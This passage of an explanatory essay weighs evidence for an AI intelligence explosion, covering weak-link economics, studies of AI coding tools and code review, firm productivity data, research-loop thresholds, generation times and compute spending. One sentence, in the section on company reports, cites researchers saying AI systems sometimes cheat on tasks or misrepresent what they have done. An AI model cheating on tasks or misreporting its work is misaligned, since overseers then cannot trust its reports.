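The limit is 2 when s is 50 percent, 10 when it is 90 percent, and 100 when it is 99 percent.

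Charles Jones derives the same limit for a whole economy, with s as the share of spending. Fully automating work that accounts for 5 percent of spending raises output by at most 5.3 percent. An intelligence explosion confined to software could therefore be dramatic for the people working on it while barely raising world output.

However, AI may come to do the remaining tasks too. Each time it automates half of the work that people still do, the limit doubles. Going from nothing to 50 percent automation raises the limit only from 1 to 2, while going from 98 to 99 percent raises it from 50 to 100. Most of the gain would therefore come at the end, so small economic effects today are weak evidence against large ones later.

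But there may be a reason people still do the last tasks left to automate, such as a law that requires a human signature. AI can also create work for people, because someone has to check what it produces. Software is the best place to see which side is right, since programmers adopted AI early and their tools record every stage of their work.

### From lines of code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and work on it together. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one who had not, and takes the second developer's figures from exactly a year earlier. It uses the earlier figures because someone who seems not to use AI today may be using it privately, which would make the comparison misleading.

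One study covered three generations of coding tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which edit code under the developer's supervision; and autonomous agents, which take a task and return finished work. Together, these tools raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by 180 percent. The number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50 percent, and the number of releases (published versions of the software) by 30 percent. The release figure covers only the first two generations, because the autonomous agents couldn't publish a release themselves.

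To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues model software production as a chain in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with further effort. If the output of one stage is multiplied by A and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the output of the next stage is multiplied by

(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the elasticity of a stage's output with respect to the previous stage's output. σ is again the elasticity of substitution, here between the previous stage's output and effort at the current stage. The best fit to the autocomplete data has θ at about 0.75 and σ at about 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for effort spent reviewing it.

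The table compares the measured increases with what the formula gives when applied stage by stage. A pull request is a proposed change that other developers can review before it becomes part of the program.

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Unlimited code, model | Interactive agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228 percent | 228 percent (starting point) | no limit | 741 percent |
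| Files | 51 percent | 54 percent | 59 percent | 187 percent |
| Commits | 36 percent | 30 percent | 32 percent | 109 percent |
| Pull requests | 11 percent | 19 percent | 20 percent | 65 percent |
| Projects | 14 percent | 13 percent | 14 percent | 26 percent |
| Releases | 10 percent | 9 percent | 9 percent | 20 percent |

In the model, even an unlimited supply of code raises releases by only about 9 percent, so autocomplete had already delivered nearly all the gain possible from faster code-writing alone. The true limit is probably higher, because developers who save time on writing can spend it on reviewing. Demirer and colleagues also regard the model as highly stylized.

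The interactive agents exceed the model's limit at every later stage. Because these agents also help developers prepare commits and pull requests, this supports the reply to the weak-link argument. The autonomous agents, which open pull requests themselves, raised pull requests by 72 percent but commits by only 34 percent. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving closer to the finished product as AI improves. The evidence for releases is weaker. Releases rose by about 29 percent among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but the estimates for two rival tools were close to zero.

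More software releases do not necessarily mean more software that people use. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and new Chrome extensions more than doubled from their 2023 level. New releases in Google's app store recovered slightly after falling for years. But in all three stores, the total ratings or downloads that each month's new releases received in their first three months stayed flat or fell. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent.

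The additional apps may be mostly bad, or they may be as good as the old ones but people don't have time to find and try them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which from their data. If the problem is users' limited time, the weak link is outside software production, and better coding tools won't remove it.

### Inside one company

App stores leave out most of the software that businesses write for themselves or sell to one another. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

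Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. A study by He and colleagues attributes only part of this rise to AI, a gain of 46 percent. That estimate comes from comparing each developer's output before and after adopting AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Two other methods gave average gains of about 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. The true effect could therefore be well below 46 percent, though those two methods probably understate an effect that grows with use.

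Review soon became a bottleneck. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded by automating much of the checking. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that received an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

That looks like AI taking over the weak link, as the reply predicts. The share of pull requests that undo earlier changes didn't rise, so quality doesn't seem to have collapsed. But this measure is coarse and would miss working code that nobody needs, and He and colleagues didn't measure the value of the additional code.

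The gains were also uneven within the company. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in collections of code created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. The newer code also used more modern technology, so its age may not be the cause. A bank or an airline that runs on decades-old programs might still gain much less than this company, especially since He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound for the industry.

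### Firms and industries

Beyond software, most firms report little change so far. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of the firms, 69 percent used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

The same executives expected that over the next three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4 percent, raise output by 0.8 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent. The productivity gain is less than half a percentage point a year. Executives may not be the best judges, because those who used AI averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Employees expected AI to increase employment slightly, so at least one group is wrong about the direction.

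Productivity statistics, which don't depend on anyone's impressions, show somewhat more. In July 2026, the Dallas Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, reported on the three sectors most exposed to AI: information, finance and insurance, and professional and technical services. Their productivity had grown by 3.7 percent a year since early 2024, compared with 1.7 percent in the rest of the economy. However, exposure measures how many of an industry's tasks AI could do, rather than how much firms use it. Other differences between the sectors could also have caused some of the gap.

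In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) found that a small set of industries accounted for most of the acceleration in US productivity since late 2022. Productivity grew faster in industries that had adopted more AI, but adoption explained little of the change in how much each industry contributed to overall productivity growth. AI may be helping the industries that use it most while the national acceleration comes largely from something else.

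The broad rise in productivity that would favor the hyperbolic-growth account hasn't appeared in these figures. The figures also are not evidence against an intelligence explosion, because its effects would reach the wider economy late.

The gap between what AI can do and what firms get out of it may also be a delay. In 1987, Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Computers bought from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganized their work and trained their staff, according to He and colleagues. If AI follows the same pattern, it will take years to affect output, even in work it can already do.

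### Why coding and mathematics came first

AI's clearest successes are in programming and mathematics, where a machine can easily check answers. Software can run a program's tests or verify a formal proof line by line. Developers can therefore train a model on millions of attempts and reward the ones that succeed, without asking a person to grade each one. Progress in these subjects would come early even if AI contributed nothing to AI research, so it doesn't show that an intelligence explosion has begun, even though AI companies run on code.

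Under the capital-feedback account too, investors looking for the highest return would direct money to coding, because companies pay well for code.

AI is strong at proving theorems, even though most theorems are of little use for building better AI. This suggests that today's concentration arises mostly because AI masters easily checked tasks first. A research loop would be a natural explanation if AI were strong only at tasks that improve AI, such as making training programs run faster. The concentration barely raises the probability of an intelligence explosion, and it doesn't lower it much either, because Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to appear in these same subjects.

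Tasks within AI research offer a better test. Cunningham and colleagues suggest recording which kinds of algorithm benefit most from AI's help. They expect larger gains where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run more efficiently, than in designing new model architectures, where testing an idea may require an expensive training run. If AI began producing better architectures while it still struggled with equally hard-to-check work elsewhere, ease of checking couldn't explain the difference. AI companies might have worked harder on their own problems, but AI would still be doing a step in the research loop that people now mostly do.

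## How strongly AI research speeds up AI research

An intelligence explosion would show up first inside AI companies, as research that gets faster because AI is doing more of it. The capital-feedback and hyperbolic-growth accounts don't require this, because capital could accumulate and a larger economy could produce more ideas even if AI research continued at its present pace. Evidence that AI speeds up AI research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself would therefore most clearly distinguish the intelligence-explosion account from the other two.

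The loop is hard to measure because AI companies keep most of the relevant data private. Cunningham and colleagues have made a rough attempt using public estimates. They set aside the slower loops through the wider economy and ask how much a better AI model must add to research before the research loop can sustain itself.

### A threshold of 15 percent

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. The loop sustains itself if three numbers multiply to more than one:

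return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × response of ECI to better algorithms > 1

Research effort combines human researchers, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, so the return is ln(3)/ln(3), or one.

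They use 6.5 for the response of ECI to training compute, which means that a tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points to a model's score. They assume that an algorithm that halves the compute a model needs raises the score as much as doubling the compute would.

With these values, each ECI point has to increase research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by more than that.

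If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, better algorithms add about 7 ECI points a year. Research effort also triples every year, so companies have been adding roughly 15 percent more effort for each of those points. AI reaches the threshold when each point improves its research ability enough to supply that 15 percent. Progress could then continue without more people or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit for engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026 alongside another model, Claude Mythos Preview, its engineers estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded.

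Since 9 is less than 15, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI research probably isn't sustaining its own acceleration yet. The three numbers multiply to a little under 0.6. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make researchers roughly ten times as productive.

### How easily the verdict changes

The growth of algorithmic efficiency is one of the least certain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold growth a year but don't use it in their calculation. Using that estimate, with research effort still tripling, gives a return to research of ln(10)/ln(3), or 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7 percent, so a gain of 9 percent per point would exceed it and the conclusion would reverse.

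The table, which is also not in their paper, shows how the threshold depends on both growth rates.

| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth of research effort | Threshold per ECI point | Is 9 percent enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15 percent | no |
| 7-fold | 3-fold | 9 percent | borderline |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7 percent | yes |
| 10-fold | 4-fold | 9 percent | borderline |
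| 10-fold | 8.5-fold | 14 percent | no |

The estimate of how fast research effort grows is also doubtful. The threefold figure reflects growth in staff and AI chips. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1 percent or less. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out because they don't know how much companies spend on running AI for coding. If such use had averaged 5 percent of research spending over those months, their method would put the growth of research effort at about 4.5-fold a year. The threshold would then be 10 percent even with tenfold growth in efficiency.

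The reversal also depends on counting AI's help inconsistently. If AI made researchers four times as productive, research effort grew too. If that gain built up over 16 months, it would have multiplied research effort by 2.8 a year. Combined with the threefold annual growth in people and chips, that makes about 8.5-fold growth a year, as in the last row of the table. The third row's answer is "yes" only if the fourfold gain counts as a benefit of AI but not as part of the research effort.

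Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. They add that a gain on people's own tasks raises total research output by less, because labor is only one input to research. The engineers were also judging Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are the gap between two other models. Technical workers surveyed by METR put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times, which over 16 points would be only 2 to 4 percent per point, too little in every row of the table.

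The loop may now be stronger than the 9 percent suggests, because that figure is an average over the whole period and the gain per point has probably been rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the gain rose steadily from zero to produce a fourfold total, it would have reached about 17 percent by the last of the 16 points, which is above their threshold. With a twofold total, it would have reached only 9 percent.

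### How fast algorithms improve

Because nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly, researchers usually estimate it as the part of AI progress that more compute doesn't explain, much as economists estimate total factor productivity. Cunningham and colleagues and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collect estimates that differ widely, partly because the estimates measure different things.

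| What improves | Yearly improvement |
|---|---|
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed level, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Compute to train an image classifier to a fixed level | 2.5-fold |
| Initial training of language models, small models | 1.5-fold |
| Initial training of language models, largest models | 2.5-fold |
| All stages of AI development, lower estimate | 3.5-fold |
| All stages of AI development, higher estimate | 10-fold |
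| Compute to run a model at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold |

Most of these have wide margins of error. For the last row, the 90 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5- to 6.8-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues, the source of the two rows on small and large models, measured progress more directly. They retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, then projected the differences to the size of the largest models. They accounted for an algorithmic gain of nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training contributed a factor of 2,700. The other changes contributed a factor of only about 2.6 over the eleven years, or 9 percent a year. Past rates of algorithmic progress may therefore greatly overstate what researchers could achieve on a fixed stock of chips.

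The trend in ECI can be used to check the tenfold estimate. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. If the response of 6.5 is right, tenfold growth in efficiency would by itself add 15 points a year, more than the observed rise. But training compute has also grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and growth at that rate would account for 9 to 10.5 of the 14 points. Better algorithms would then have contributed 3.5 to 5 points a year, which corresponds to efficiency roughly doubling each year. With research effort tripling, the threshold would be between 22 and 31 percent per point.

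The trend in ECI is therefore evidence against the case in which the conclusion reverses, but it doesn't rule that case out, because companies have published little about training compute since 2024 and its growth may have slowed. In the extreme case where algorithms produced all 14 points, the threshold would be 8 percent, just below the estimated gain of 9 percent.

### More AI researchers and better ones

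ECI measures capability as a single number. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates two ways AI progress can help AI research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute. In this model, acceleration can be self-sustaining on fixed compute only if both improve fast enough.

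If AI can write code but can't decide which experiment to run, that decision still limits the pace of research even as AI gets cheaper. If AI instead learns to do nearly every research task but never gets cheaper to run, the company can run only as many AI researchers as before and has to spread them over more tasks. A fixed workforce can't sustain the same rate of progress as ideas get harder to find.

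Each of the two has its own return, which must exceed one. The paper estimates that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year (0.92 in natural logarithms) and research effort nearly 2.4-fold (0.86). Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives a return of 1.07 for efficiency.

The return for capability takes more steps, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. The paper substitutes METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI model completes half the time. The calculation runs as follows:

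1. The time horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days since 2023.
2. Only about 46 percent of that growth came from better software, and the rest from more compute.
3. If research tasks vary in length as METR's 96 test tasks do, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do.
4. Comparing how fast the remaining human work shrinks with the growth of research effort gives a return of 3.45.

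The third step is the least secure. METR chose its tasks to test AI, and real research may contain many more long projects.

With these figures, both returns exceed one and AI research could sustain its own acceleration. But the efficiency result is very sensitive to the growth in research effort, which the paper measures by staff alone. With threefold growth, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return on efficiency would be 0.84 instead of 1.07, and the conclusion would change.

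The paper also draws all the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both returns exceed one in 49 percent of the draws. The paper explicitly says this is not a 49 percent chance of an intelligence explosion, because the share depends on ranges chosen to span the published estimates. The draws are more useful for finding out which input matters most. In the fifth of draws with the slowest growth in efficiency, both returns never exceed one together, while in the fastest fifth they do in 85 percent of draws. Knowing that growth rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together.

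Chan and colleagues are more optimistic about the strength of the loop. They cite Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data to estimate returns to research effort of between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if AI did all the research, the return stayed in that range and nothing else held progress back. But a separate estimate for computer chess is only 0.83, too low for acceleration.

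### Fast progress and self-amplification

Money and staff can make progress fast even while the reproduction number defined by Burtsev is below one, so speed alone isn't sufficient evidence of self-amplification. He splits the number into three parts:

R = χ × a / σ

Here, a is the extra research productivity that an improvement in AI could bring if nothing got in the way. χ is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system after testing, integration and training. σ is how much harder further progress becomes as a result of the same improvement.

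Suppose, with invented numbers, that an improvement could make research 10 percent more productive, that 60 percent of this benefit reaches the next system, and that further progress becomes 5 percent harder. R is then 1.2, and the effect of the improvement grows to 1.2 times its original size after one development cycle and 2.5 times after five. If the staff who check AI's work fall behind and only 40 percent of the benefit reaches the next system, R drops to 0.8 and the effect shrinks to a third of its original size over five cycles. Because the AI is equally capable in both cases, a company could start a self-amplifying process without a better model, by improving how it tests and adopts AI's work.

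Fast progress isn't necessary for self-amplification either. Burtsev shows that, however much money a company spends, the effect of an improvement can't grow faster than

ln(R) / τ

per year, where τ is the length of a development cycle in years. With R at 1.2 and a cycle of six months, the effect takes at least 1.9 years to double. An observer could easily mistake that for an ordinary good period.

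Burtsev's simulations show that feedback from AI to research could bring powerful systems forward by decades without an intelligence explosion as the account defines it. He assumes that without any feedback, broad human-level AI would arrive after 24 years and a much stronger system after 96. With feedback that always stays below the threshold, they arrive after about 21 and 74 years. In another run, R rises modestly above one, but research gets harder and R falls back before human-level AI arrives. The two systems then arrive after about 13 and 25 years. He chose these settings as illustrations, and no one has measured a or σ, so the results aren't forecasts.

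### How long each cycle takes

A loop that amplifies itself still may not produce the most extreme curve, in which capability becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord proves exactly when it does, for improvements that arrive in steps. Two conditions must hold:

- Capability passes every limit if the cycles continue forever.
- The generation times (the lengths of the successive cycles) add up to a finite total.

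He illustrates the theorem with an example that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years and AI takes over the research behind this. After the first doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. Because 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

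In this example, each cycle doubles computer speed, and the curve becomes vertical because the cycles get shorter. If every cycle instead took a year, capability would still be finite at every date, even if the improvement factor grew greatly with each generation, because only a finite number of cycles would have finished.

Generation times must also approach zero fast enough for capability to become infinite at a finite date. If they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year and so on, the first ten cycles take 2.9 years, the first hundred take 5.2 and the first million about 14. The total grows without limit, so capability is still finite at every date.

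Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If a cycle in Solomonoff's example can't take less than three months, the cycles shrink as before for the first 3.75 years, and then speed doubles every three months. That is a 16-fold increase each year, but it is exponential growth. Ord expects something similar in AI research, with a period of acceleration as machines replace people, then very fast exponential growth, and finally a plateau. He warns that even a constant tenfold speedup would be dangerous, because it would pack a decade of progress into each year.

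Ord's proof also implies that a few years of measurements cannot show whether the generation times have a finite total, because that depends on all the future cycles. He treats an elasticity above one as only limited evidence for an explosion.

Data on generation times are scarce. Burtsev assumes a cycle of half a year without measuring it. Ord gives only rough magnitudes: seconds for AI that rewrites the software tools around a model, months for a better way of training, and decades for a new technology for printing chips. Chan and colleagues report that a training run can take three months or more, although companies can keep improving a model after its main training.

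Release dates are the easiest figures to find. OpenAI released GPT-2 eight months after GPT-1, and the intervals before GPT-3, GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-6 were about 16, 33, 29 and 13 months. The intervals lengthened and then shortened, which looks nothing like Solomonoff's series, but the last two changes were both decreases, as an intelligence explosion would require.

These intervals are a poor measure of generation time. A company chooses when to use a new version number, releases smaller improvements in between, and can use a model in its own research before releasing it. A model released soon after the last one may also be only slightly better, as with Claude Opus 4.8, which scored one ECI point above 4.7. A more useful measure would be the time from the day researchers start working with a better model to the day its contributions are part of the next one.

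### What the companies report

The companies have published several measures of how much AI contributes to their research, almost all based on their own records or their employees' estimates.

| Measure | Reported value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approved code at Anthropic written by AI | low single digits in January 2025, over 80 percent in May 2026 | company records |
| Lines of code each Anthropic engineer merges per day | about 8-fold rise from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | company records |
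| Productivity of Anthropic engineers using AI | about 4-fold | engineers' estimates |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision | 1 percent in March 2026, 26 percent in August 2026 | company ratings |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding by AI | 100-fold rise in six months | company records |
| Productivity of technical workers using AI | 1.4- to 2-fold | METR survey of workers |

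The figures for code are the largest but the least informative, because developers can produce far more code without finishing much more software. Even if an eightfold increase in merged code meant an eightfold increase in research over the same 16 ECI points, the gain would be 13 percent per point, still below the 15 percent threshold.

Anthropic's automation index, which rose from 1 to 26 percent, is closer to the quantity the growth models use. The company divided its work on AI models into 378 categories of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated it. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't check them or see which tasks remain to be automated.

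This striking rise may still have only a small direct effect on output. By the weak-link formula, fully automating 26 percent of the work raises output by at most 35 percent (1/(1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35) if nothing else changes. AI also helps with tasks that people still lead, so the total gain could be larger.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that works under human direction and can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is a claim about what AI can do, and a company could have such a system and still make discoveries at the same rate as before, for example if its researchers spent the time they saved checking the system's work.

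Some evidence suggests that AI can help with research judgment as well as coding. Anthropic compared its models' choices of the next step in a research project with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview's choice was better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. This result is also self-reported, but it concerns a skill that people might otherwise keep supplying.

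Most of the counter-evidence comes from long, messy work. The best models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours on well-defined optimization problems, but they solve few complex debugging problems. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's own debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, so people have to intervene. They also agree with Cunningham and colleagues that the gains so far are below the threshold for an intelligence explosion, although they think newer systems are probably approaching it.

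### Acceleration that began too early

AI progress has sped up on two broader measures. METR's time horizons doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025 overall, but every 131 days from 2023 onward. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before.

This acceleration resembles what the intelligence-explosion account predicts, but AI can hardly have caused most of it, because it began before AI was much use to researchers. Both measures had sped up before February 2025, when studies still showed no clear benefit from AI for engineers. More compute and new training methods developed by people are likelier causes.

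ECI has also risen at a fairly steady rate since then. A steady rise in points corresponds to exponential growth in the measure of capability that Cunningham and colleagues use, so self-sustaining acceleration should eventually increase the number of points gained each year. A single step up followed by a constant rate looks more like a one-time gain. But this pattern doesn't rule out a loop that has only just crossed the threshold, since Burtsev's result implies that the first few cycles would look almost the same.

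Time horizons will help little with the next stage. METR's tasks take a person at most 16 hours, and the organization warns against using them to estimate longer horizons. Ord's more basic objection is that a model that never failed at this kind of task would have an infinite time horizon, yet might still learn slowly from new experience or lack originality. The horizon could therefore rise sharply without an intelligence explosion, simply because AI had mastered one kind of work.

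Whether progress is "exponential" depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess computers, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculate depends less on the choice of scale. If Epoch AI made each ECI point half as large, the gain in research per point would halve, the number of points from better algorithms would double, and the product would stay the same.

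### Data that would settle more

Most of the missing figures are ones that AI companies already have or could collect. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish, among other things:

- the compute used to train models since 2024, to pin down the growth of algorithmic efficiency;
- how research spending divides among staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and how fast each part is growing;
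- total research spending each year, with a price index, because chips get cheaper while wages don't;
- staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers and senior from junior people;
- the share of technical advances that AI produced, and how well AI does on real training problems as opposed to benchmarks.

They found almost no public data on spending to run AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* says the most valuable figure would be how fast the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance is falling in the best models. Ord proposes that companies report their generation times for both initial training and later training on tasks with checkable answers.

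Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standardized reports, because companies' current voluntary reports are incomplete and uneven. Companies may have good reason to resist, since a breakdown of their research spending would help competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest reporting to governments and independent auditors, which would partly avoid that problem.

The calibration depends on how much a better model adds to research, which even full accounts wouldn't show. To measure it, Cunningham and colleagues want a randomized trial. A company could, for example, give half of its research teams its newest model and the other half one that scores five ECI points lower. If the gain is 15 percent per point, the teams with the newer model should get about twice as much research done.

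## What spending on compute reveals

Outsiders can't see most of what happens inside AI companies, but they can see roughly how much money goes into chips and data centers. That spending has risen very fast. As the earlier example showed, though, a boom is consistent with all three accounts, so it does little by itself to distinguish them.

The accounts differ more over what would happen if the spending stopped. A software-driven intelligence explosion should keep accelerating on the chips already installed. Under capital feedback, progress should rise and fall with investment, and fade once companies only replace worn-out equipment. In the version of hyperbolic growth where machines do the research, existing machines would keep producing ideas, but more slowly as ideas got harder to find, unless better software let more machine researchers run on the same chips.

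Nobody has stopped spending on compute for long enough to show what would happen. OpenAI announced pauses in training in 2026, but so far they have been too short and too partial to serve as a test. The available evidence is indirect and concerns who pays for the chips, how much of AI's progress comes from them, and whether the resulting AI brings in enough revenue to buy more.

### Who pays for the chips

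Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about 725 billion dollars in 2026, 77 percent more than the year before, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported after the first quarter's results. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. The 725 billion dollars is a little over 2 percent of the US economy and less than 0.7 percent of world output. Some of it goes to warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, and some is spent outside the US.

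The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 percent of US output in the first half of 2025 but 92 percent of its growth. The 92 percent figure overstates AI's contribution to growth, because the category includes ordinary computers and software, and because much of the equipment is imported. A chip made in Taiwan adds to American investment, but statisticians subtract imports when they calculate output, so buying it adds almost nothing to American output.

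AI revenue is smaller than the investment but growing faster. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about 105 billion dollars a year in August 2026, up from 30 billion at the start of the year. These are run rates, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. Combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, so growth sped up as the companies got larger, which is extremely rare. The two companies' figures aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic books the full price when a customer buys its models through a cloud provider, while OpenAI books only its cut. The total may also be out of date. In late September, Axios reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI was near 70 billion dollars a year, while You and Bye had counted about 40 billion.

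The generative AI market is approaching 200 billion dollars a year. Even if all of that revenue went into new data centers, it would cover little more than a quarter of what the four big companies planned to invest. So for now, returns from AI can't be financing most of the next round of investment, although a data center has several years to earn back its cost.

The four big companies can draw on profits from advertising, online shopping and ordinary cloud computing. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such businesses. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' budgets come largely from outside investors, who pay for the earnings they expect from AI later.

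A hypothetical company earns 40 billion dollars a year, spends 20 billion on serving customers and 50 billion on research, and investors cover the 30 billion shortfall. If they lose confidence, research has to shrink to 20 billion, however good the company's latest model is. If instead revenue doubles and the cost of serving customers rises to 30 billion, the company can pay for all its research itself. Capital feedback inside the AI industry describes this second situation, while in the first, investors are betting that the second will come.

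Spending on compute fits the capital-feedback account for the economy as a whole. A supporter could argue that investors' money is mostly profit from elsewhere, and that markets moving it to the highest expected return is the loop Land describes. But investors also moved money this way in every bubble that later burst, so the spending supports the account much less than the returns would.

### Splitting progress between compute and algorithms

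If progress came entirely from more compute, it would end when the spending ended. A common way to separate the contributions of compute and algorithms is to multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency. The product, called effective compute, is the compute needed to train the same model with older algorithms.

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so take 4.5. Estimates of efficiency growth, as we saw, range widely, with threefold and tenfold a year among the more commonly cited. Since growth factors multiply, their logarithms add, and the share of algorithms is

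ln(3) / (ln(3) + ln(4.5)) = 1.10 / 2.60 = 42 percent

or about 60 percent if efficiency grows tenfold.

| | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of effective compute | 13.5-fold | 45-fold |
| Share from algorithms | 42 percent | 60 percent |
| Time to match one year's present progress if training compute stops growing | 2.4 years | 1.7 years |

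If algorithms kept improving at the same pace, as the last row assumes, a freeze on training compute would slow AI progress a good deal but not stop it. That result would fit neither pure capital feedback nor an intelligence explosion already under way.

The split is similar to the one in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which attributes 46 percent of time-horizon growth to software, though the share could be anywhere from 31 to 71 percent.

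The assumption behind the last row is doubtful, however, because companies also use compute to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. Nearly all the rest went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Chinese companies seem to divide their compute in similar proportions. So part of the 42 or 60 percent credited to algorithms also depended on compute, and a freeze on all compute might slow the gains from algorithms as well as those from compute.

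Some algorithmic gains also shift spending on compute from training models to running them. Epoch AI dates the current trend in its capabilities index, 14 points a year, to September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. Models without this ability have gained only 6 points a year. By one estimate, the switch to reasoning helped about as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute, but longer reasoning makes each use of a model more expensive.

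### Algorithms that need scale

The split has a deeper problem if an algorithm's value depends on the amount of compute used with it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested for this dependence in the retraining experiments mentioned earlier.

Researchers first removed the improvements in a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute, and their savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over the older type of network, but the advantage with all the improvements in place was only 7.9-fold.

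They then compared two designs at different sizes: the LSTM, the usual design for language models before 2017, and the transformer, which replaced it. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. The transformer's design was the same in both measurements, and its advantage grew because it gained more from scale.

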